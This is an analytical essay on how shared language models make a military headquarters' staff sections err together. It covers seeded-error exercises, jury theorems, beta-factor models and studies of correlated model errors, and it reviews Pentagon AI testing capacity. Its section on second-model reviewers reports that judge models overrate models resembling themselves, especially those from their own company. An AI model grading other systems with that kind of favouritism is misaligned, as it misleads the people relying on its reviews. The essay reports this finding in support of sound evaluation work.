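In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 people separately wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They found the same pattern and traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous order from a commander could likewise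 cause staff estimates to fail together.

Whether the designer should adjust for difficulty depends on the purpose. A commander who wants to know how many mistakes will get through should use the raw count, because hard questions come up in war too. To find out whether the shared model causes the joint failures, the designer can score ordinary and difficult questions separately. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary and extreme test cases, and compares the number of joint failures in each group with the number that chance would produce. In the table, chance would produce 4 joint failures, give or take about 1.6, so 14 is far more than chance would explain.

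Third, a model may already know how a past event turned out. If asked whether Iraq had biological weapons in 2002, it can answer from the post-war inquiries. Such questions make the sections look accurate but show little about shared errors on new questions. A common check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Four of five leading models appeared to have seen the answers, even though every event in the test came after their cutoffs, because models know more about the period close to the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with another that cannot have seen the outcomes.

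An easier option for a headquarters is to use only events after the cutoff. It must also remove later documents from the store, and a date filter may not be enough. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited web search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, a subject relevant to the question only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. Another unit's unpublished records from last month avoid most of these problems, and the officers taking the test won't remember them either.

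The fourth trap affects forecasts given as probabilities. Testers usually calculate the error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% therefore has an error of −0.4 or +0.6. Two forecasters' errors on one event both include the same outcome, so they rise and fall together even when the forecasts have nothing in common.

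Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen. Each makes forecasts scattered independently around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcomes contribute 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors, and the forecasts contribute 0.01. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, so a tester would think that one was copying the other.

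Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used this kind of error to compare three language models on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the models work as "a single oracle with noise". Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 study with different questions. The models may well share errors, but the 0.77 cannot show how much, because two people guessing at random could have a higher correlation.

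The remedy is to have human staff answer the same questions without the model and score them with the same measure. If two officers working by hand have an error correlation of 0.75 and two using the model have 0.77, the model has added very little correlation. If the correlation between the officers working by hand is 0.4, the model has probably added a lot. The tester can also compare the forecasts for events that happened separately from those for events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so the correlation between the two guessers falls to zero. The human comparison is still necessary, because two careful forecasters with the same sound evidence will be surprised by the same events.

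The US Air Force has scored people and machines on the same planning problems. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), evaluators judged 48% of the human courses of action viable, against 97% for the best AI tool. The humans were at a disadvantage because most had trained for air operations and faced unfamiliar problems involving other services, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing data to suit it. A fair baseline would use officers doing their usual jobs with their usual references. Measuring shared error would also require results for each problem, because the published percentages don't show whether the people and the tools failed on the same ones.

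### Planting errors in an exercise

A seeded error is a known mistake planted in an exercise. It tests the whole checking process, including the meetings where sections compare figures, whereas past questions test separate facts. The people who run the exercise from outside the staff should plant the errors in the shared parts listed in the inventory.

| Shared part | Error to plant | Who could catch it |
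|---|---|---|
| Base model | Change a figure in an answer before the section receives it | An officer who works out the figure by hand |
| Instructions | Delete the line that asks for the enemy's most dangerous action | A planner who starts from the commander's order |
| Document store | Leave in an old bridge report and withhold the new one | An officer who asks the engineers for their latest inspection |
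| Data feed | Freeze the reported unit positions for six hours | Anyone who hears the units on the radio |
| Earlier AI products | Remove the word "probably" from a summary | An analyst who looks up the original report |

For each planted error, the exercise staff record the correct version, where it can be found, and which sections could catch the error. Each error should be detectable from the available evidence, because otherwise officers could catch it only by luck. The staff should tell officers that the exercise contains errors, but not how many or where. This warning makes officers more watchful than usual, so the results will probably be better than everyday performance. The staff should keep all planted material in a separate copy of the document store and delete that copy afterwards, so that false information, such as a wrong bridge rating, doesn't reach the real store.

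The sections should record what they find before they meet, and the exercise staff should then count the errors that remain in the plan that reaches the commander. Say there are 50 errors that all three sections could catch. Intelligence misses 15 of them, operations 20 and logistics 25. If their misses were unrelated, 3 errors would get past all three (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% of 50). If 12 do, the sections are missing the same errors. The exercise staff should then give the same errors to a comparable staff working without the model. If about 12 get through there too, the cause is probably training or doctrine.

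Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a test like this outside the military, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving them to a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Pooling their reviews helped, raising the total to 93, but every reviewer missed the other seven. If the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Several of the systems were versions of one model, which partly explains why they missed the same errors. All seven were also omissions, in which Litvak had deleted something from a paper, such as the statement that it reported every measure the researchers took.

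A headquarters should therefore delete information as well as change it in these tests. In the Taiwan exercise described earlier, the students and the model both left out the same subject, and a test that used only wrong figures would not have detected this shared omission.

Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, so it is worth trying the errors on a few people before the exercise. Planting errors of varying difficulty also gives a more useful result, because a single catch rate for the whole staff means little unless the reader knows how hard the errors were to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its planted errors from subtle to blatant and finds that almost every system catches more of the blatant ones.

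The exercise staff also need to count false alarms, which Litvak did not do, because a section that objected to every line would catch every error but halt planning. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, ranging from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Rating teaching videos is very different from military planning, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will catch most of a model's mistakes.

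The time available for checking can change how many errors reviewers catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. It caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A staff that has a quiet week for an exercise may catch errors that it would miss if it had only an hour. The exercise should therefore run at the speed of a real operation. Its staff should also record which sources each reviewer opened, because signatures from three sections that looked only at the same summary amount to one check.

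### How much testing is enough

A small test is weak evidence of a low miss rate, even if the staff catches every seeded error. Catching 30 out of 30 rules out miss rates above about 10% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a miss rate of 10%, the staff would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). When the staff misses none, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of seeded errors, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 errors. If the staff misses one error in 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

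Those figures assume the trials are independent. They are not if all thirty planted errors are wrong bridge ratings, which test the same weakness, or if the same tired officers see them all in one exercise. Spreading the errors over several exercises and kinds of mistake gives a better estimate. Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.

Correlations need even more data. With 100 questions, the 0.63 in the example could plausibly be anything from about 0.4 to 0.8. Klein and colleagues find that the range is still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, and wider if the estimators are nearly always right, because there are few errors to compare. They recommend calculating the range by bootstrapping. A computer draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the measure. It repeats this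 thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the range.

A headquarters cannot spare its officers for 400 questions every month, but it can run that many through the models automatically at little cost and have the officers answer a smaller sample. Litvak paid about 30 cents a paper for the best-performing model. The large test shows which errors the models share, and the sample shows how many of those errors the officers remove.

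The headquarters has to test again after every change to the model, the prompts or the documents. A new model requires the full test, but after a new bridge report it may be enough to repeat the questions that depend on that bridge. Litvak points out that companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Asking the same short set of questions every week would help reveal such changes. The full test needs new questions each time, because officers remember the old ones and the answers may end up in the document store.

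### Who could run the tests in the US defence department

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, so a headquarters may need to repeat its tests often. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends continuous certification for units that use AI to support decisions, though it is less clear who would certify them. It also recommends that these units share their performance figures with testers and data scientists.

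One candidate for measuring this is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently tests weapons under realistic conditions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*) report that Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025. They say the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to models that change every few months. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, linked staff cuts to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The Pentagon says the cuts save money, while critics quoted in Terrill (2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*) warn that they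 could lead to expensive mistakes. The Pentagon has also ended its public weapons testing reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge who is right.

The other candidate is the Pentagon's office for responsible AI, which has been developing ways to test models. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry say it began work on clearer testing processes in the spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. Its parent, the Chief Digital and AI Office, has since become the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the renamed organisation to publish more about its work, as its predecessor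 did.

Congress has authorised a testing sandbox, a team drawn from several offices to assess AI models, and a committee to settle who is accountable for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry write that by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and set up none. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon should pay for more testing now, before the assessment team has finished its standard methods.

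Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no part of the Pentagon can independently test generative AI at the required scale. They want Congress to fund outside centres, and name MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as places that already do classified evaluations. Their case is strongest for tests of whole models, which need specialists and a lot of computing power. A seeded-error exercise needs a staff, a scenario and a few people to keep score, which staff colleges and large headquarters already have.

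In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, the Maven software identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, although those figures date from 2024 and the software has changed a great deal since. The corps could use the same kind of test to measure how often the software and the analysts get the same objects wrong, but it would need to keep the result for every image, because that overlap cannot be calculated from the two averages.

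## Working out what agreement is worth

Once a headquarters has measured the correlation between its sections' errors, it has to decide how far to trust them when they agree. This takes a different calculation depending on whether the sections are averaging estimates of one quantity, voting on a yes-or-no question, or looking for each other's mistakes.

### Averaging estimates of one quantity

Take n estimates of a bridge's load limit. Assume that they are equally accurate, that their errors average zero and have variance s² (the average squared error), and that any two of them have error correlation r. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring the sum gives n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each averaging s², and n(n − 1) terms in which one estimate's error multiplies another's, each averaging rs². Dividing by n² gives

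variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

The second part, (1 − r)/n, shrinks as more estimates come in, but the first part, r, does not. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) splits the variance the same way for panels of language models that label texts.

If the estimates were independent, the variance would be s²/n. The effective number of estimates is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

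effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/r. The table shows how quickly it gets there.

| Estimates | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 5 | 2 | 1.3 |

The 0.77 is the average correlation Spiro reported for three language models. The outcomes of the events inflate it, as explained earlier, so it is used here only as an example of a high correlation.

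Suppose each estimate of the load limit is typically off by 10 tonnes. The average of five independent estimates would be off by about 4.5 tonnes. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average would be off by 6 tonnes. At 0.77 it would be off by 9, so the four extra estimates would remove only one tonne of error.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the estimates share. If a table that ignores corrosion also biases all five estimates upward by 8 tonnes, the typical error at a correlation of 0.2 rises from 6 tonnes to √(6² + 8²) = 10 tonnes, the same as for a single unbiased estimate.

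### The jury theorem and shared evidence

The usual argument for asking several people a yes-or-no question is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. Then, for groups of odd size (to avoid ties), a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of nine 98.0%.

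Independence matters because a majority corrects one section's mistake only when the other sections are still likely to be right. If one section's error makes the others more likely to err, the majority is less likely to correct it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated".

Keeping voters apart doesn't make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence each other can still make the same errors because they have seen the same witness reports, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot, noisy room. Three staff sections that write their estimates separately but use the same document store can share errors in the same way.

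The theorem can still fail when the shared evidence is treated as given. Once everyone has read the same bridge report, their remaining errors, such as misreadings, may well be independent. But if the report is out of date, each reader is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding readers makes a wrong majority more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. In that version, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

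For example, suppose a document store is sound on 90% of questions and misleading on the other 10% because some of its documents are out of date. A section using it gets 87.5% of the first kind right and 12.5% of the second, so it is right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three such sections is right 86.6% of the time, and adding more sections cannot raise that above 90%. Replacing the out-of-date documents would help more than adding three more sections.

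Researchers have also studied how much correlation the theorem can tolerate. According to Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), Ladha showed in 1992 that very large groups still reach the right answer if the average covariance between voters (their correlation before adjusting for scale) is small enough. Pivato extends this to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance becomes small as the group grows. That could happen in a large electorate where each person talks to only a few others, but not in a headquarters that keeps adding sections that use the same model, because each new section is about as correlated with the old ones as they are with each other.

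In that case some error always remains. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how much for an unlimited number of models. They give each model a hidden score on each question, partly shared with the other models and partly its own, and count an error when the score falls below a threshold. If the hidden scores have correlation ρ and each model is right with probability p, the lowest possible error rate is

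Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 11.7%, even with the best possible method of combining the answers. The correlation between the errors themselves would be only about 0.3 in this case, so a fairly modest correlation is enough to stop a large panel from becoming reliable.

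Some jury models include an opinion leader, whom the other voters copy with some probability. A language model that several sections use has much the same role. Pivato cites the philosopher David Estlund's result that opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable under certain conditions. A shared model could also improve officers' decisions if it were much more accurate than they are, but their agreement would then reflect little more than the model's accuracy.

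The classical theorem also assumes equally good voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On one question set, the majority vote matched the most common human answer 77.7% of the time, while the best single model matched it 84.2% of the time. A headquarters that knows which source is best on a kind of question may do better to follow it than to take a vote.

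### When all three sections agree

A commander often hears that all the sections agree and wants to know how likely they are to be right. Suppose three sections answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time (51.2/52).

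If their errors are correlated, the calculation needs an assumption about how the errors bunch together. A common choice is the beta-mixed model, which Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, sets out for three voters. On any one question, every section has the same chance of being right, and the sections err independently given that chance. The chance varies from question to question, following a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. For average accuracy p and error correlation r, its two parameters are

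a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r.

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. That curve has a large heap near 1 and a smaller one near 0, so there are many questions that almost any section would get right and a few that almost any section would get wrong. The probability that all three are right is

a(a + 1)(a + 2) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)(a + b + 2)] = (0.8 × 1.8 × 2.8) / (1 × 2 × 3) = 67.2%.

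Swapping a and b in the numerator gives the probability that all three are wrong, (0.2 × 1.2 × 2.2)/6, or 8.8%. The sections are now unanimous on 67.2% + 8.8% = 76% of questions, and when they are unanimous, they are right 88.4% of the time (67.2/76).

| Error correlation | All three right | All three wrong | Split | Unanimous answer is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 48.0% | 98.5% | 89.6% |
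| 0.2 | 58.2% | 3.4% | 38.4% | 94.5% | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 67.2% | 8.8% | 24.0% | 88.4% | 81.6% |
| 0.77 | 74.3% | 14.6% | 11.0% | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

So correlation makes agreement both more common and less reliable. If the correlation rose from 0 to 0.5, a commander who judged the staff by how often it agreed would think it had improved, even though the number of unanimous mistakes in 100 questions would have risen from about one to about nine.

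The result holds even with a rough estimate of the correlation. A test with 100 questions might put the correlation anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Across that range, the share of unanimous advice from these sections that is right falls from 90% to 83%, well short of 98.5% throughout.

Kohli found a similar pattern on 1,000 questions from another set, where the nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The models all gave the same answer on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent models would have been right about 99.98% of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was still useful evidence. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer. Some of these errors are debatable because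 people also disagreed about the questions. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent ones.

The percentages in the table combine "yes" and "no" answers, so the commander also has to allow for cases where one answer is rare. Suppose the enemy attacks on one night in ten, and each of three sections is right 80% of the time whether an attack is coming or not. With independent errors, a unanimous warning is right 87.7% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, all three sections correctly warn of an attack on 6.72% of nights (0.1 × 67.2%) and all three give a false alarm on 7.92% (0.9 × 8.8%), so a unanimous warning is right only 46% of the time. It is still worth acting on because it raises the chance of an attack from 10% to 46%, but more than half of these warnings will be false alarms.

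Agreement can be worth even less when the sources share a habit of giving one particular answer. Zhang collected daily calls to buy or sell large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. In calm markets, when all three gave a call on the same stock, they unanimously said "buy" 97% of the time. Those calls were right 61.9% of the time, but the stocks rose 53.2% of the time anyway. Zhang proves that as this shared habit grows stronger, the accuracy of a unanimous "buy" approaches the rate at which stocks rise. Similarly, if three staff sections nearly always say the enemy won't attack tonight, they will be right on most nights, but the commander will learn almost nothing from their agreement.

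Zhang also reports an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. However, the shared outcomes inflate this correlation much as they did Spiro's.

### Checks that catch mistakes

Much of the checking in a headquarters involves looking for mistakes in a plan. The commander then needs to know how many mistakes every section will miss. Reliability engineers have a simple method for this, the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear reactors in the mid-1970s. (Its beta is a proportion and has nothing to do with the beta distribution.)

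Suppose each check misses a proportion Q of the mistakes. A proportion β of those misses come from common causes, and the model assumes that a common cause defeats every check at once. The other misses are independent. With n checks, the proportion of mistakes that get past all of them is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

If each of three checks misses 10% of mistakes and 30% of those misses have causes common to all three, then all three will miss the same mistake about 3% of the time (0.03 + 0.07³), compared with the 0.1% worked out earlier for independent checks.

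Almost all of the 3% comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on n. Two checks would miss 3.5% and ten would miss 3.0%, so adding more checks of the same kind after the second helps little. A designer can reduce βQ either by making each check better or by removing common causes, and halving Q helps about as much as halving β.

When the staff in the earlier example adopted a language model, βQ rose from 2% (a fifth of a 10% miss rate) to 5% (five sixths of a 6% miss rate), so more mistakes got through.

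An exercise with seeded errors can provide a rough value for β. In the earlier example, the three sections missed an average of 20 of the 50 planted errors, and all three missed the same 12, so β is roughly 12/20, or 0.6. The estimate is rough because the model assumes equally good checks, and these sections differed a lot.

The effective number of estimates is the wrong measure here because it describes how precise an average is, and an average can be fairly precise even when all the estimates in it occasionally fail together. With Q at 10% and β at 30%, the error correlation between any two checks is about 0.28, so three checks have an effective number of 1.9. Yet they miss about 3% of mistakes, while two independent checks would miss only 1%.

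The beta-factor model probably overstates joint failures in a headquarters, because it assumes that any common cause defeats every check. Intelligence and operations might both rely on an out-of-date report while logistics, which keeps its own records, notices the problem. Engineers have extended the model with separate proportions for causes that defeat two checks and causes that defeat three, but a headquarters would need many seeded errors to estimate those proportions.

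### Unequal correlations and rare joint failures

The effective-number formula assumes that every pair of estimates has the same correlation, which is rarely true. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used 21 language-model set-ups as judges. It reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The overall average was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent ones.

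Using the mean correlation is harmless when taking a simple average of equally accurate estimates, because the mean is the only feature of the correlations that affects the variance. But it can mislead a commander who wants to know which agreements to trust. Suppose intelligence and operations use one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while logistics works separately, with unrelated errors. Each section is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. When intelligence and operations agree, they are right 81% of the time, barely more often than either alone. When intelligence and logistics agree, they are right 94% of the time. The average correlation of 0.3 hides this difference, so the commander should see the correlation for each pair.

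Even the correlations between every pair of sections don't determine how often three sections are wrong together. Suppose three sections are each right 80% of the time, and the correlation between any two sections' errors is 0.5. They must then be unanimous on 76% of questions, but all three could be wrong on anywhere from 4% to 12% of questions. Their unanimous advice could therefore be right anywhere from 84.2% to 94.7% of the time. The beta-mixed model's 88.4% is a reasonable guess within that range.

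Such guesses can be accurate. Turkmen and colleagues fitted their hidden-score model to the pairwise errors of 12 language models on true-or-false medical questions, and its predictions of how many would fail on the same question closely matched the actual counts. But those failures came from a large test of general medical knowledge, and a headquarters also has to worry about a single false document that fools everyone.

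Suppose such a document makes all three sections wrong on one question in 100, and their errors are otherwise independent. If each section is still right 80% of the time overall, the correlation is only about 0.04, which could not be distinguished from zero in a test of ordinary size. Yet all three sections are wrong on 1.7% of questions, about double the 0.8% expected if their errors were fully independent. A designer should therefore count the questions every section got wrong and look into each one, as well as calculating the correlation.

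The effective number also depends on what the tester counts as an error. Li and colleagues had 32 language models label sentences and compared the labels with those of large groups of people. When they scored each label as right or wrong, the 32 models were worth about two independent votes. When they compared the panel's mix of labels with people's, the models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. A measure of how varied the errors were gave between 4.2 and 6.5. A contractor who says a set of models is "worth six" should have to explain which measure produced that figure, because a panel can make more varied errors and still give a less accurate average.

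### Counting only the sections that could have noticed

All of these calculations assume that the sections are answering the same question or have a similar chance of catching the same mistake. Constraint checks often break this assumption. If a plan contains a wrong figure for fuel consumption and only the logistics section could recognise it, that figure has had one check, even if three sections signed the plan. With a miss rate of 10%, 100 out of 1,000 such mistakes would get through. The beta-factor model with n = 3 would put the number at 30, and assuming independence would put it at one.

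A designer should therefore count n separately for each important judgement, including only the sections with the knowledge and information to notice an error in it. The inventory of shared sources already lists who could contradict each part. For many judgements n will be one or zero, and then the section's own accuracy matters more than any correlation.

Where two or more sections do answer the same questions, the simplest way to measure what their agreement is worth is to count how often they are right when they agree. In the earlier test of 100 questions, operations and logistics were both right on 74 and gave the same wrong answer on 10. They were therefore right on 74 of the 84 questions on which they agreed, or 88%, compared with 80% for either section alone. A commander can use that figure directly if the new question resembles the ones in the test.

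## What studies show about different models' errors

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models from different companies are wrong on the same questions far more often than they would be by chance. American headquarters could already give each staff section a different company's model, since the Pentagon's general portal offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, but this would not restore independent checks. A second company's model is still a better check than asking the first model again.

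### Wrong answers on exam questions

Kim and colleagues analyzed models' answers from two public leaderboards. The first had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the second had answers from 71 models to 14,042. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The chance rates differ because most questions on the first leaderboard had ten options and those on the second had four.

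On the smaller leaderboard, the team found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong option about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often than two average models. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5. Using different suppliers therefore helps somewhat, but a headquarters that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may be choosing models that are especially likely to share wrong answers.

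Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim's team knew of no public connection between them.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 models, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own group. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

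Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, which probably exaggerate how correlated models' errors are. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, but a staff officer estimating a bridge's rating has no such list to choose from. Faults in the answer key also matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong on five questions in 100, those faults could explain up to an eighth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, and up to half for a model that scores 90%. This could account for some of the rising similarity between models' errors.

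Kim's team also ran a test closer to staff work, in which 20 models from five companies rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. The team rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and counted the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. Two models of average accuracy from different companies had an error correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The hand ratings are debatable, and an odd one would count as an error for every model.

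### Using a second model as the reviewer

A headquarters might instead have a model from one company write the estimate and a model from another review it. Kim's team tested a simple version of this by marking every model's answers against those of a single judge model. The judge overrated weaker models, particularly those from its own company. It underrated models better than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answers were wrong.

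Goel's team asked nine models to mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because more accurate models resembled the judges more, but the pattern remained after the team controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

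These judges are far weaker than current models, and Goel and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't prove similarity caused the higher marks. Shared factual errors could explain the link, however. If two models both put a 60-tonne tank's weight at 50 tonnes, the second will approve the first one's choice of bridge even if the bridge is too weak. A stronger reviewer has fewer factual errors, but it will still pass mistakes that follow from the ones it shares with the writer.

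### Votes against the best single model

Kohli's panel of nine models judged pairs of sentences from three question sets. On the first set, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. They were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 independent votes on the other two sets, and to 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

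People did better by the same measure, with ten human annotators worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence sets. Kohli simulated each group of ten by drawing answers at random from the hundred that people had given to each question, instead of following ten people through the whole test. Those hundred answers also determined the answer key, which favours the people. The result suggests that human mistakes on these questions overlap less than the models' do, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

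Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies than between models from the same company, with average correlations of 0.39 and 0.44. The three pairs with the most correlated errors were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Each model was wrong on about 32% of the questions. With these average correlations, when one model is wrong, another from the same company will also be wrong about 62% of the time, and one from a different company about 59% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be 32%.

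Kohli also reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random. These changes had little effect on the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. But all nine models received the same changes, so the test doesn't show what would happen if each model had different instructions.

A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), tested a wider range of models, 15 from twelve providers, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

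In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models scored 88.0% on medical questions and the best single model scored 88.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vote cost about ten times as much as the single model.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
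| Sentence pairs, third set (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two answers (Kohli) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Medical questions (*From Small to Large*) | 12 | 88.0% | 88.3% |

The table slightly understates the value of voting, because the testers identified the best model after seeing the answers, while a headquarters has to choose one beforehand. The 15 models in the law test averaged 74.6%, so the vote scored almost ten points higher than a model picked at random would on average, and it beat eleven of the 15. Voting is therefore reasonable protection against picking a weak model, but a poor choice if the headquarters can tell which model is best.

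Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. The figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A commander given 15 answers would still have to work out which one to believe.

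### Forecasts, trades and essay marks

Unlike exam questions, which have fixed answers, much of a staff estimate is a forecast or a judgement of degree. Spiro reports an error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro states that this makes the three models worth about 1.3 independent ones, but the standard formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. The 1.3 figure is the upper limit for an unlimited number of models with that correlation.

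Neither number reliably measures how much the models share, because the events' outcomes inflate the correlation. Spiro also flagged 27% of the questions because the models had probably seen the answers in training, but excluding those questions hardly changed the correlation.

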